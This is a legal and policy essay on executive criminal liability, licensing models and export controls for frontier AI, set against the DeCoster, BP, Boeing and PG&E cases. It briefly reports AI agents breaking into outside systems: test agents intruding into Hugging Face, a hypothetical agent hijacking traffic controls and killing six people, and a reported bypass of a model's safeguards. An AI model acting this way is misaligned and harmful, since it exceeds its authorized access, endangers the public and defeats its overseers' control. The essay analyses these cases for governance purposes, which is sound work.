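An AI executive charged under a similar law might argue, truthfully, that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. Prosecutors would answer that the executive could have withheld the model. The defense would probably fail for anyone with the authority to delay a release, but it might protect a safety engineer who asked for a delay and was overruled.

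Neither Dotterweich nor Park received a prison sentence, but Jack and Peter DeCoster did. They ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. In 2010 officials traced a salmonella outbreak to its farms, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters. The company paid a $6.8 million fine, according to the law firm Katten's *DeCoster Decision*. Father and son each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor as responsible corporate officers and received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The government acknowledged finding no evidence that anyone at the company knew the eggs were contaminated.

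The appeals court in St. Louis upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), and some of the facts resemble a broken safety commitment. Quality Egg's written food safety plan stated that the company tested its flocks for salmonella, but investigators found that it had never done so. No regulation required the company to test its eggs until July 2010, so skipping those tests before then was not a crime in itself. The judges still treated it as evidence of negligence because tests of the barns had repeatedly come back positive.

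A skipped voluntary test can therefore help convict an executive if another law prohibits what happened next. The DeCosters' crime was shipping adulterated eggs. If that had been legal, prosecutors could not have used the neglected safety plan against them in a criminal case.

### Convictions after three industrial disasters

The best-known American disaster prosecutions of recent years produced large differences between what companies paid and what individuals suffered.

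| Defendant | Crime | Required state of mind | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP (Deepwater Horizon) | 11 counts of manslaughter, plus obstruction of Congress and two environmental crimes | Negligence for the deaths | $4 billion in total; five years' probation |
| Transocean, the rig's owner | Water pollution | Negligence | $400 million |
| Donald Vidrine, BP supervisor on the rig | Water pollution | Negligence | 10 months' probation, 100 hours of community service, $50,000 in restitution |
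| Don Blankenship, head of Massey Energy (Upper Big Branch mine) | Conspiracy to violate mine safety standards | Willfulness | One year in prison; $250,000 fine |
| Pacific Gas and Electric (Camp Fire) | 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire, under California law | Criminal negligence for the deaths; recklessness for the fire | About $3.5 million |

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded in April 2010, killing 11 men. According to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, BP admitted that its two senior supervisors on board had seen clear signs of oil and gas entering the well and had negligently caused the deaths. The court made the company hire outside monitors for safety and ethics.

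Prosecutors charged the two supervisors, Donald Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, with 22 counts of manslaughter each, and none of those counts reached a jury. Half were for seaman's manslaughter. In *United States v. Kaluza* (2015), the appeals court in New Orleans held that this offense did not cover the two men, because they supervised drilling and the statute applied only to people responsible for operating, maintaining or navigating the ship. Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case* reported that prosecutors then dropped the involuntary manslaughter counts because the evidence did not amount to gross negligence. That left each man facing one misdemeanor count of pollution. Vidrine pleaded guilty, and Kaluza was acquitted at trial.

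Two other BP employees, charged over their conduct after the explosion, also avoided prison (McGill, 2016, *10 months' probation for ex-BP rig supervisor in oil spill*). BP had pleaded guilty to seaman's manslaughter two years before the court decided that the statute did not cover its supervisors. A large company may accept a doubtful charge in order to move on from a disaster, but a person facing up to 10 years in prison on each count has a strong reason to argue that the law does not cover them.

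Don Blankenship's case is the main example of a chief executive going to prison, though it was not about negligence. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia in 2010, a jury found that he had conspired to willfully violate safety standards, but his conviction was explicitly not linked to the explosion (Mother Jones, *Notorious Coal Baron Don Blankenship Sentenced to a Year in Prison*, 2016). He was acquitted of felonies that could have brought 30 years (Associated Press, *Ex-coal exec Blankenship sentenced to year in prison*, 2016). He received one year, the maximum for his misdemeanor.

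The Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise, California, in 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E pleads guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over Paradise fire* (2020) reported that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) acknowledged not properly maintaining the equipment that started the fire. Its fine was the legal maximum but came to less than $42,000 per death. The company also agreed to cover $500,000 of the district attorney's costs, among other payments, but prosecutors charged none of its executives, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Counts of Manslaughter in Camp Fire*.

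Workplace safety law is weaker still. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer who willfully violates a safety standard and causes a worker's death faces at most six months in prison for a first offense. Congress has not changed that maximum in more than half a century. Most other executives have never faced much personal liability under federal law, which partly explains why AI executives face so little.

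### Does any such duty cover a frontier developer?

In each of the federal cases, a law already governed the activity. Mine operators had to meet safety standards, food companies could not ship adulterated eggs, and the law prohibited spilling oil into the Gulf. Defendants could break those rules through negligence. Federal law contains no general crime of running a business negligently, and publishing a safety framework does not create one.

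With no federal safety statute for frontier models, a prosecutor would have to find a duty in a law about something else:

- Food and drug law also covers medical devices, which can include software. A developer that marketed a model for diagnosing cancer could have duties under this law, and the *Park* doctrine would apply to its executives. A general chatbot is probably not a device merely because people ask it about their symptoms.
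- Consumer product law requires companies to report dangerous defects. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives for failing to report dehumidifiers that caught fire. But the law was written for physical goods, and its criminal provisions require a knowing and willful violation.
- Workplace law protects workers, and no federal workplace standard requires a developer to test its models.
- Pollution law would matter if an agent caused a spill, for example by opening valves at a chemical plant. The offense would be the spill, whatever else the agent had done.

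These laws could cover particular uses of a model, but none would make it a crime to skip a safety test on a general-purpose model.

### Six deaths after a canceled test

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) imagines an AI system that hacks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. Suppose the developer had promised to test every new model for attempts to break into outside systems. With a competitor about to release its own model, the chief executive cancels the three-week tests despite a written objection from the head of safety. A month later, an agent working for a delivery company breaks into the traffic system to give its trucks green lights, and six people die.

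A jury might well consider the chief executive grossly negligent, and federal involuntary manslaughter carries up to eight years in prison. But the offense applies only in places under special federal jurisdiction, such as military bases and certain ships, and not on an ordinary city street. If one of the six had died on an Army base, federal prosecutors might be able to charge only that death.

The hacking statute would not help unless someone at the company intended the break-in. Fraud charges would depend on whether the company had claimed to have run the tests. The responsible corporate officer doctrine only determines which people are responsible for a company's violation. The chief executive seems to fit it, since he had the power to run the tests and received a warning much like Park's letter from the FDA, but prosecutors would have no violation to charge him with.

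Prosecutors might have a stronger case if one of the trucks overturned and spilled fuel into a river. That could support a charge of negligent pollution, although it would be hard to prove that the canceled test caused the spill. The maximum penalty would be a year in prison, and as in Vidrine's case, the conviction would be for pollution rather than for anyone's death.

The result could be quite different if the developer had sold the same model to hospitals for calculating drug doses, skipped the checks required for medical devices, and caused six fatal overdoses. The software would probably count as a medical device. Selling an adulterated device is a misdemeanor under the same section of the law the DeCosters violated, so the chief executive could face up to a year in prison on each count, even without proof that he knew about the defect.

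In the traffic case, a local district attorney would be the most likely prosecutor. State manslaughter laws apply to deaths on ordinary streets and do not depend on a federal safety rule, which is why a county prosecutor could charge PG&E.

### Should executives face prison?

Baker thinks criminal liability is the simplest way to make AI companies careful. He compares their leaders to drunk drivers, who go to jail because they knowingly make an accident much more likely. He argues that the leaders of AI companies also know their products are dangerous and take the risk for money. He does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI well or to prosecute in the public interest, so he hopes the states will act.

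The comparison to drunk driving works well as a moral argument, but it also shows a gap in federal law. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely, because legislatures have set a limit on blood alcohol, which police can measure. Congress has set no similar limit on releasing untested models. Baker writes that existing laws can deal with the harms of AI, which is more plausible for state law than for federal law. He also suggests that executives might spend much of the rest of their lives in prison, but the DeCosters got three months, Blankenship got a year, and Boylan got four years after 34 deaths.

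Writing for Common Dreams, Les Leopold accepts that the law may need to change, and he wants legislators to amend it so that executives cannot escape responsibility by delegating an illegal act to a machine. He thinks permits and hearings would be cumbersome and inadequate compared with criminal penalties.

The oldest objection is that it is unfair to punish people who did nothing they knew to be wrong. Justice Frank Murphy made it in his dissent in *Dotterweich*, writing that "guilt is personal". Business groups made a similar argument in a brief supporting the DeCosters. They argued that the Constitution does not allow prison for an offense that requires no fault, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*.

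The DeCosters lost, but two of the three judges had serious doubts about imprisoning an executive who was not even negligent. One judge in the majority upheld the sentences only because the DeCosters had been negligent, and the dissenting judge would not have allowed prison at all. A law on AI could largely meet this objection by requiring proof of negligence. Juries would then have to decide what a reasonable developer does, which is difficult while the companies disagree about which tests are necessary. The decision would be easier if a chief executive had canceled a test that his own company had called essential.

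Another worry is that prosecutors will blame whoever was closest to the accident. Kaluza's lawyers said the government was making him a scapegoat, according to ProgramBusiness' *BP Hit with Record Fine Over Gulf Oil Spill*. Prosecutors accused him and Vidrine of misjudging a pressure test on the rig. Most of BP's team for the well worked on shore, but none of the onshore engineers faced manslaughter charges. At an AI company, the equivalent might be an engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet while trying to meet an executive's deadline. The *Park* doctrine ought to help, because it focuses on the people with the power to fix the problem. But Frankfurter declined to define how far down a company responsibility goes, so prosecutors could still charge someone fairly junior.

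Fear of prison could also make people inside a company less candid. The letter to Park became evidence against him, and in the traffic case the head of safety's written objection would be the best evidence against the chief executive. Other executives might prefer not to receive such memos. Avoiding them offers the most protection against charges that require willfulness, like Blankenship's, although deliberately avoiding the truth risks a finding of willful blindness. It offers less protection against charges of negligence, because a jury can convict an executive for what he should have known.

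But negligence law can discourage testing. The positive results from the barns helped convict the DeCosters, and a developer that never runs a test has no alarming results to explain. If the law required the test, a missing result would be evidence of a violation.

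## Licensing in nuclear power, aviation and medicines

Federal law requires companies in nuclear power, aviation and medicines to run tests and show the results to an agency before they operate or sell anything. Officials can therefore act without waiting for an accident or finding that a company lied.

### A reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may run a commercial reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Owners of older plants needed a permit to build and then a license to operate. Newer projects can get a combined license. Southern Nuclear applied for combined licenses for two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2008, and the NRC granted them in 2012. Southern still could not load fuel into the first reactor until August 2022, when the NRC confirmed that the finished reactor met its design and test requirements.

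Inspections began long before that. In 2021, NRC inspectors at Vogtle found that workers had not properly separated safety-related electrical cables, and Southern had to fix them. Once a reactor is running, the NRC keeps resident inspectors there, traditionally at least two per site. The operator must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency.

A company can usually ask for a hearing before an NRC order takes effect, but the commission can make an order effective immediately if safety requires it or the violation was willful. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. The NRC fined the owner $1.25 million and individual operators smaller amounts.

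The maximum fine is now $372,240 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Carelessness alone is not a crime under the Act, but a person who willfully runs a reactor without a license can go to prison for ten years, and one who willfully breaks the NRC's safety rules can get two years.

These powers depend on what the NRC knows. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection because similar reactors had developed cracks. The operator, FirstEnergy, persuaded the commission to let the plant run until February. When workers examined the reactor, they found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections. It paid $28 million to resolve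 the criminal case, and juries convicted two former employees, who received probation.

### An airliner

A new airliner needs several approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate approves the design, and a production certificate approves the factory's system for building it. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can fly. A manufacturer that identifies certain dangerous defects must report them within 24 hours.

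If the FAA finds a danger later, it can ground every aircraft of that type at once. It can also use the production certificate to pressure the manufacturer. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and then capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It did not raise the cap until October 2025.

### A drug

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA can also stop a trial at any point with a clinical hold.

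Elevidys, a gene therapy from the company Sarepta for a fatal muscle disease, has been through most of this system. In 2018 the FDA put an early trial on hold because a batch of raw material contained stray DNA, and let it resume about two months later. The agency approved the therapy in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk, after a senior official overruled reviewers who doubted that it worked. A year later it extended the approval to older patients and to those who could not walk.

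In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment with Sarepta's therapy. That July, the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. The FDA soon allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk, and in November it limited the approval to those patients.

The FDA could have moved to suspend the license if Sarepta had kept refusing, which helps explain why a request was enough. The FDA's formal procedure for withdrawing a drug can be very slow when a company fights it. In October 2020, the agency proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a follow-up trial found no benefit, but Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

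FDA investigators can enter drug factories, and refusing them entry is a crime. Shipping an adulterated drug is also a crime, even if done by accident, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine extends that liability to executives.

### The three regimes beside frontier AI

The table compares these systems with federal law on frontier AI in December 2026.

| | Advance approval | Inspection | Duty to report incidents | Stop order | Largest civil penalty | Criminal liability | Liability of individuals |
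|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | To build and to operate | Resident inspectors | Within one hour of declaring an emergency | Immediately effective order | $372,240 per violation per day | Willful violations | People who violate willfully |
| **Aviation** | Design, factory and each aircraft | FAA staff, with much of the work delegated to manufacturers | Within 24 hours for certain defects | Emergency grounding | $75,000 for most company violations; $1 million* for knowingly withholding safety-critical design information | Mainly fraud and false statements | People who took part; pilots and mechanics can lose their certificates |
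| **Medicines** | Human trials and sale | Factories and trial sites | 7 or 15 days for serious unexpected reactions | Clinical hold; emergency suspension | $10 million* per proceeding for continuing breaches of certain safety requirements; none for most violations | Misdemeanor without proof of intent; felony with intent to defraud | Responsible corporate officers, even if they did not know |
| **Frontier AI** | None | None | No general duty | No general power; the FTC must ask a court | $53,088 per violation per day, usually only for breaking an existing FTC order | Fraud, false statements and intentional hacking | People who took part with the required intent |

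*Amount in the statute, before adjustment for inflation.

Fines are small in the licensed industries too. A reactor operator that broke one rule every day for a year would owe at most about $136 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The larger difference is that the agencies that license nuclear power, aviation and medicines can stop an activity themselves, while officials have no equivalent power over AI except through export controls.

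### What Boeing kept from the FAA

The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard test of licensing because the FAA had almost every power in the table and 346 people still died. Boeing developed the aircraft to compete with a more fuel-efficient rival and presented it as an update to an existing design. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it was the twelfth derivative of a plane the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate.

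Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. Congress allows the FAA to delegate this work because the agency has too few engineers to do it all. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The Boeing employees knew the aircraft well, but they worked for the company that wanted it approved.

The criminal case concerned how much training pilots would need, a decision the FAA had kept for itself. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which caused its nose to pitch up in a certain sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. In June 2015, Boeing employees told the FAA group responsible for training that MCAS could activate only in that turn, which an ordinary passenger flight would not make.

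That was true at the time, but Boeing later expanded MCAS to work at nearly any speed, including around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA officials who judged whether the plane was airworthy about the change, but not the ones who decided on training.

Boeing had a financial reason to limit the training. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could complete the cheaper course on a tablet in a few hours, while the next relevant level required a full flight simulator. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally chose the cheaper course, assuming that Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.

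Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague, who replied that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them. The exchange appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, in which Boeing admitted that the two men then hid what they knew from the training group. The chief technical pilot twice asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its report on the aircraft. The FAA did so, and pilots' manuals did not mention the system.

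In the agreement, the conspiracy starts with that chat rather than with the inaccurate briefing, because by then the men knew that the FAA was relying on outdated information and that it was their job to correct it. Their silence could be a crime because they had that responsibility.

### The crashes and the grounding

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA's training group learned only after the crash how widely the system could operate.

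The FAA could have grounded the aircraft then. Instead, it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on a fix. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency still let the planes fly.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS activated again, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. By January 2020 Boeing had put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion.

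### How the prosecution ended

Prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. This offense covers using deceit to obstruct an agency's lawful work, even if the government loses no money, so prosecutors did not have to prove a scheme to obtain money or property, as they would for wire fraud. In the 2021 agreement, they promised to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance program and met other conditions.

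Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, but most of it was compensation. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion, including sums Boeing had already paid them, and victims' families $500 million. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, equal to Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company might never be caught. The grounding cost Boeing more than 70 times as much as the criminal penalty.

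The agreement protected the company but not its employees, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, with fraud. The judge dismissed two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts because he did not consider MCAS a "part", although Boeing had admitted in its agreement that it was one. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner of the other four counts after deliberating for less than two hours. As with BP, the case against an individual failed after the company had accepted responsibility for a crime.

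Boeing's three-year agreement with the government had almost expired when the panel blew off the MAX 9. In May 2024 the government said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the conspiracy charge, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected to a diversity provision in the process for choosing an outside monitor and to the court's small role in supervising Boeing.

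By May 2025, prosecutors no longer wanted a conviction. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), they agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid a second $243.6 million penalty, paid the families $444.5 million, and spent $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, including what it had spent since July 2024. The two penalties together equalled the legal maximum, which was twice what Boeing had saved on training. According to Fortune (2025), the deal had no independent monitor and let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

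O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he had no authority to reject it (The Daily Record, *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case*, 2026). Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. In May 2026 it refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The government can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

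Licensing thus allowed prosecutors to charge Boeing with a crime. The FAA had asked specific questions and acted on the answers, and its records showed what Boeing had left out. No comparable record exists for most AI safety commitments. Boeing's punishment still came years after the crashes, and nobody went to prison.

Licensing did not prevent the crashes, and more honesty from Boeing might not have been enough to prevent them either. In 2022 O'Connor ruled that the families were victims of Boeing's conspiracy because they had shown that it directly harmed them, which supports the view that candor about MCAS would have saved lives. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed a longer chain of errors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification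 had complied with the agency's rules, which would mean that the rules were inadequate.

### Would a license work for AI?

The idea of licensing frontier AI became prominent in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that developers might need a government license to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. Its contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every proposal. The paper considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where other rules seemed inadequate, and said it could be excessive for the models of the time. The intrusions of 2026 strengthen the paper's case for licensing, but four features of AI would make a license hard to design.

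**There is no agreed standard for how safe an AI model must be.** The FAA expects a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers cannot calculate a comparable failure rate because they cannot list all the ways a model might fail. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage and relied too much on evaluators' judgment.

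Aviation's numbers are less reliable than they look because they can depend on assumptions about how pilots will react. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize and correct an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds, so it did not classify the failure as catastrophic and let the system rely on a single sensor. The FDA uses no fixed number and instead weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular disease. That approach would not transfer easily to a general-purpose model, which has too many uses. An AI agency could start by requiring precautions it can check, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet, but meeting those conditions would not prove that the model was safe.

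**Models keep changing.** A developer can retrain a released model, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each task. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that someone would have to define what counts as a "new" model. Requiring a license for every small update would make the system unworkable, but requiring one only for major changes would give companies a reason to call their changes minor.

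Aviation has the same problem, though it develops more slowly. The 737 MAX was derived from a 1967 design, and the FAA based its training decision on a description of MCAS that went out of date within months. An AI license would need to impose a firm duty to report important changes, and the agency would need to be able to detect when a company had not reported them.

**AI models can be dangerous before release.** OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so requiring a license to sell the model would not have prevented the break-in. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem and compared a license to develop a model to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need and to the federal rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

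Drug trials are another useful model. A developer could need permission to run hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and an agency could pause those tests after an incident. If OpenAI knew about the earlier RubyGems hack at the time and had been required to report it, officials could have suspended similar tests until the company improved its isolation. But developers run tests constantly, so a 30-day wait for each one would be impractical, and one permit would have to cover a category of tests under stated conditions.

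**Most of the experts work for the companies.** Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without enough expertise could end up serving the industry it supervises. An AI agency would be tempted to let developers' employees certify their employers' models, as the FAA did with aircraft manufacturers. The Accord's internal safety teams would be obvious candidates for this role.

Delegation can work only if those employees are free to refuse approval. After the crashes, Congress gave the Boeing employees who act for the FAA more protection from interference. Yet in September 2025 the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured one of them to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. It proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and hundreds of other alleged violations.

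### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should focus on the few companies that build the most powerful models rather than on each model. They give the example of a law that would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They chose spending as the test because it changes more slowly than the technology and is easier for officials to measure.

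Their main example of a rule tied to models is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with computing power above a set threshold. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which improved their answers by using more computing power after training. o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

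A rule could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to test for them. A company already covered because of its spending would not escape regulation by skipping a test.

They compare AI developers to banks. A finished drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later, whereas a bank's bad decision can quickly make a safe product risky. Many of the risks at an AI company also come from how it operates, including weak security, a disloyal employee or several models working together. OpenAI's control over many agents at once failed in July, and examining a single model on its own might have missed the danger.

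This approach would avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Companies could report regularly to the government on any dangerous abilities or behavior they had found, and report major decisions in between. A developer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with such evasion. The authors take more seriously the objection that, if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies whose models have them.

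Regulators could also license both companies and models. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a license could cover either an activity or the organization carrying it out, and the FAA already certifies both Boeing's designs and its factories. Company-wide supervision might not have fixed Boeing's problems, though. The 2021 agreement required Boeing to run a company-wide program to prevent and detect fraud, and it reported to prosecutors on its progress at least every three months. The government still concluded in 2024 that the program was inadequate.

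Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the rules should be. They describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants receive, and say they might disagree with each other about the details. Bank supervision works partly because officials can close a failing bank. If Congress applied such rules to AI companies without giving any agency a similar power, officials would learn about more of the dangerous tests, but the developer would still decide whether to stop them.

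## Export controls and emergency powers as a substitute for licensing

The federal government came closest to issuing a stop order on AI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within hours. The department did not go to court or show that the company had broken any rule. Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive American goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries, and the department had never before used them to restrict access to an AI model.

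### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was open to the public. Anthropic intended Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, for government bodies and selected companies. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic now needed a license to send either model abroad, to transfer it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

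Nothing in that list stops Americans from using the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. The export restriction therefore had the effect of recalling a product that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), had reached hundreds of millions of people.

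According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique revealed only minor vulnerabilities that officials already knew about and that other public models could find. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

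In his letter, Lutnick warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported.

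On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos without a license. The administration had also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown reports that a second developer, which it does not name, announced the same day that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. The developer described this as a government request, not an order, and had told the government who the partners were.

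Commerce dropped the license requirement for both Anthropic models in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would restore Fable worldwide the next day. According to DW, the company had agreed, in return for the lifting of controls, to look for security risks and address them proactively, among other things. The letter of 26 June also recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

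So Commerce used its power to extract new safety commitments, not to enforce an old one. These commitments have more force than a public pledge because Commerce can send another letter if Anthropic ignores them. But they are worded so vaguely that outsiders can't tell what would count as ignoring them.

### How a letter can create a license requirement

Most American products need no export license. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, list more than 3,000 items that may need one and also restrict exports to particular buyers and for particular uses. BIS can also privately tell a single company that it now needs a license for an item that previously didn't require one. Officials call this notice an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

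Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they usually concern specific customers and often precede a public rule. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction, since it is hard to see how it covers ordinary civilians in countries such as Norway.

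Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval. One department can therefore impose a global restriction quickly and without persuading any other.

Under the 2018 Act, a person who willfully violates export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties do not require intent and can reach $300,000 per violation (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can also bar a company from exporting.

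If Anthropic had kept serving 1,000 foreign customers without a license, and each counted as one violation, the maximum civil penalty would have been at least $300 million. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. A manager at Anthropic who knew about the letter and still gave a foreign colleague a copy of Mythos would have risked prison, no matter how thoroughly the company had tested the model.

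### Is using a chatbot an export?

Under export law's "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. For example, if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are controlled and an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a file containing them in San Francisco, that counts as an export to India. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case because they are the technology itself.

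An ordinary customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model is a considerable stretch, partly because BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. BIS also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, in opinions that cloud companies still rely on. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

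Commerce has two possible replies. One is that access would leak the technology, because foreign developers can "distill" a model by asking it a vast number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code (the version of a program that a computer runs), even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce would have to explain why slow extraction matters for AI models but not for ordinary programs.

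The other reply, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model explains how to build a cyberweapon whose export the government restricts, that answer may be information "necessary" to develop a controlled item. This is the better argument, but it supports blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, a point the two sides disputed.

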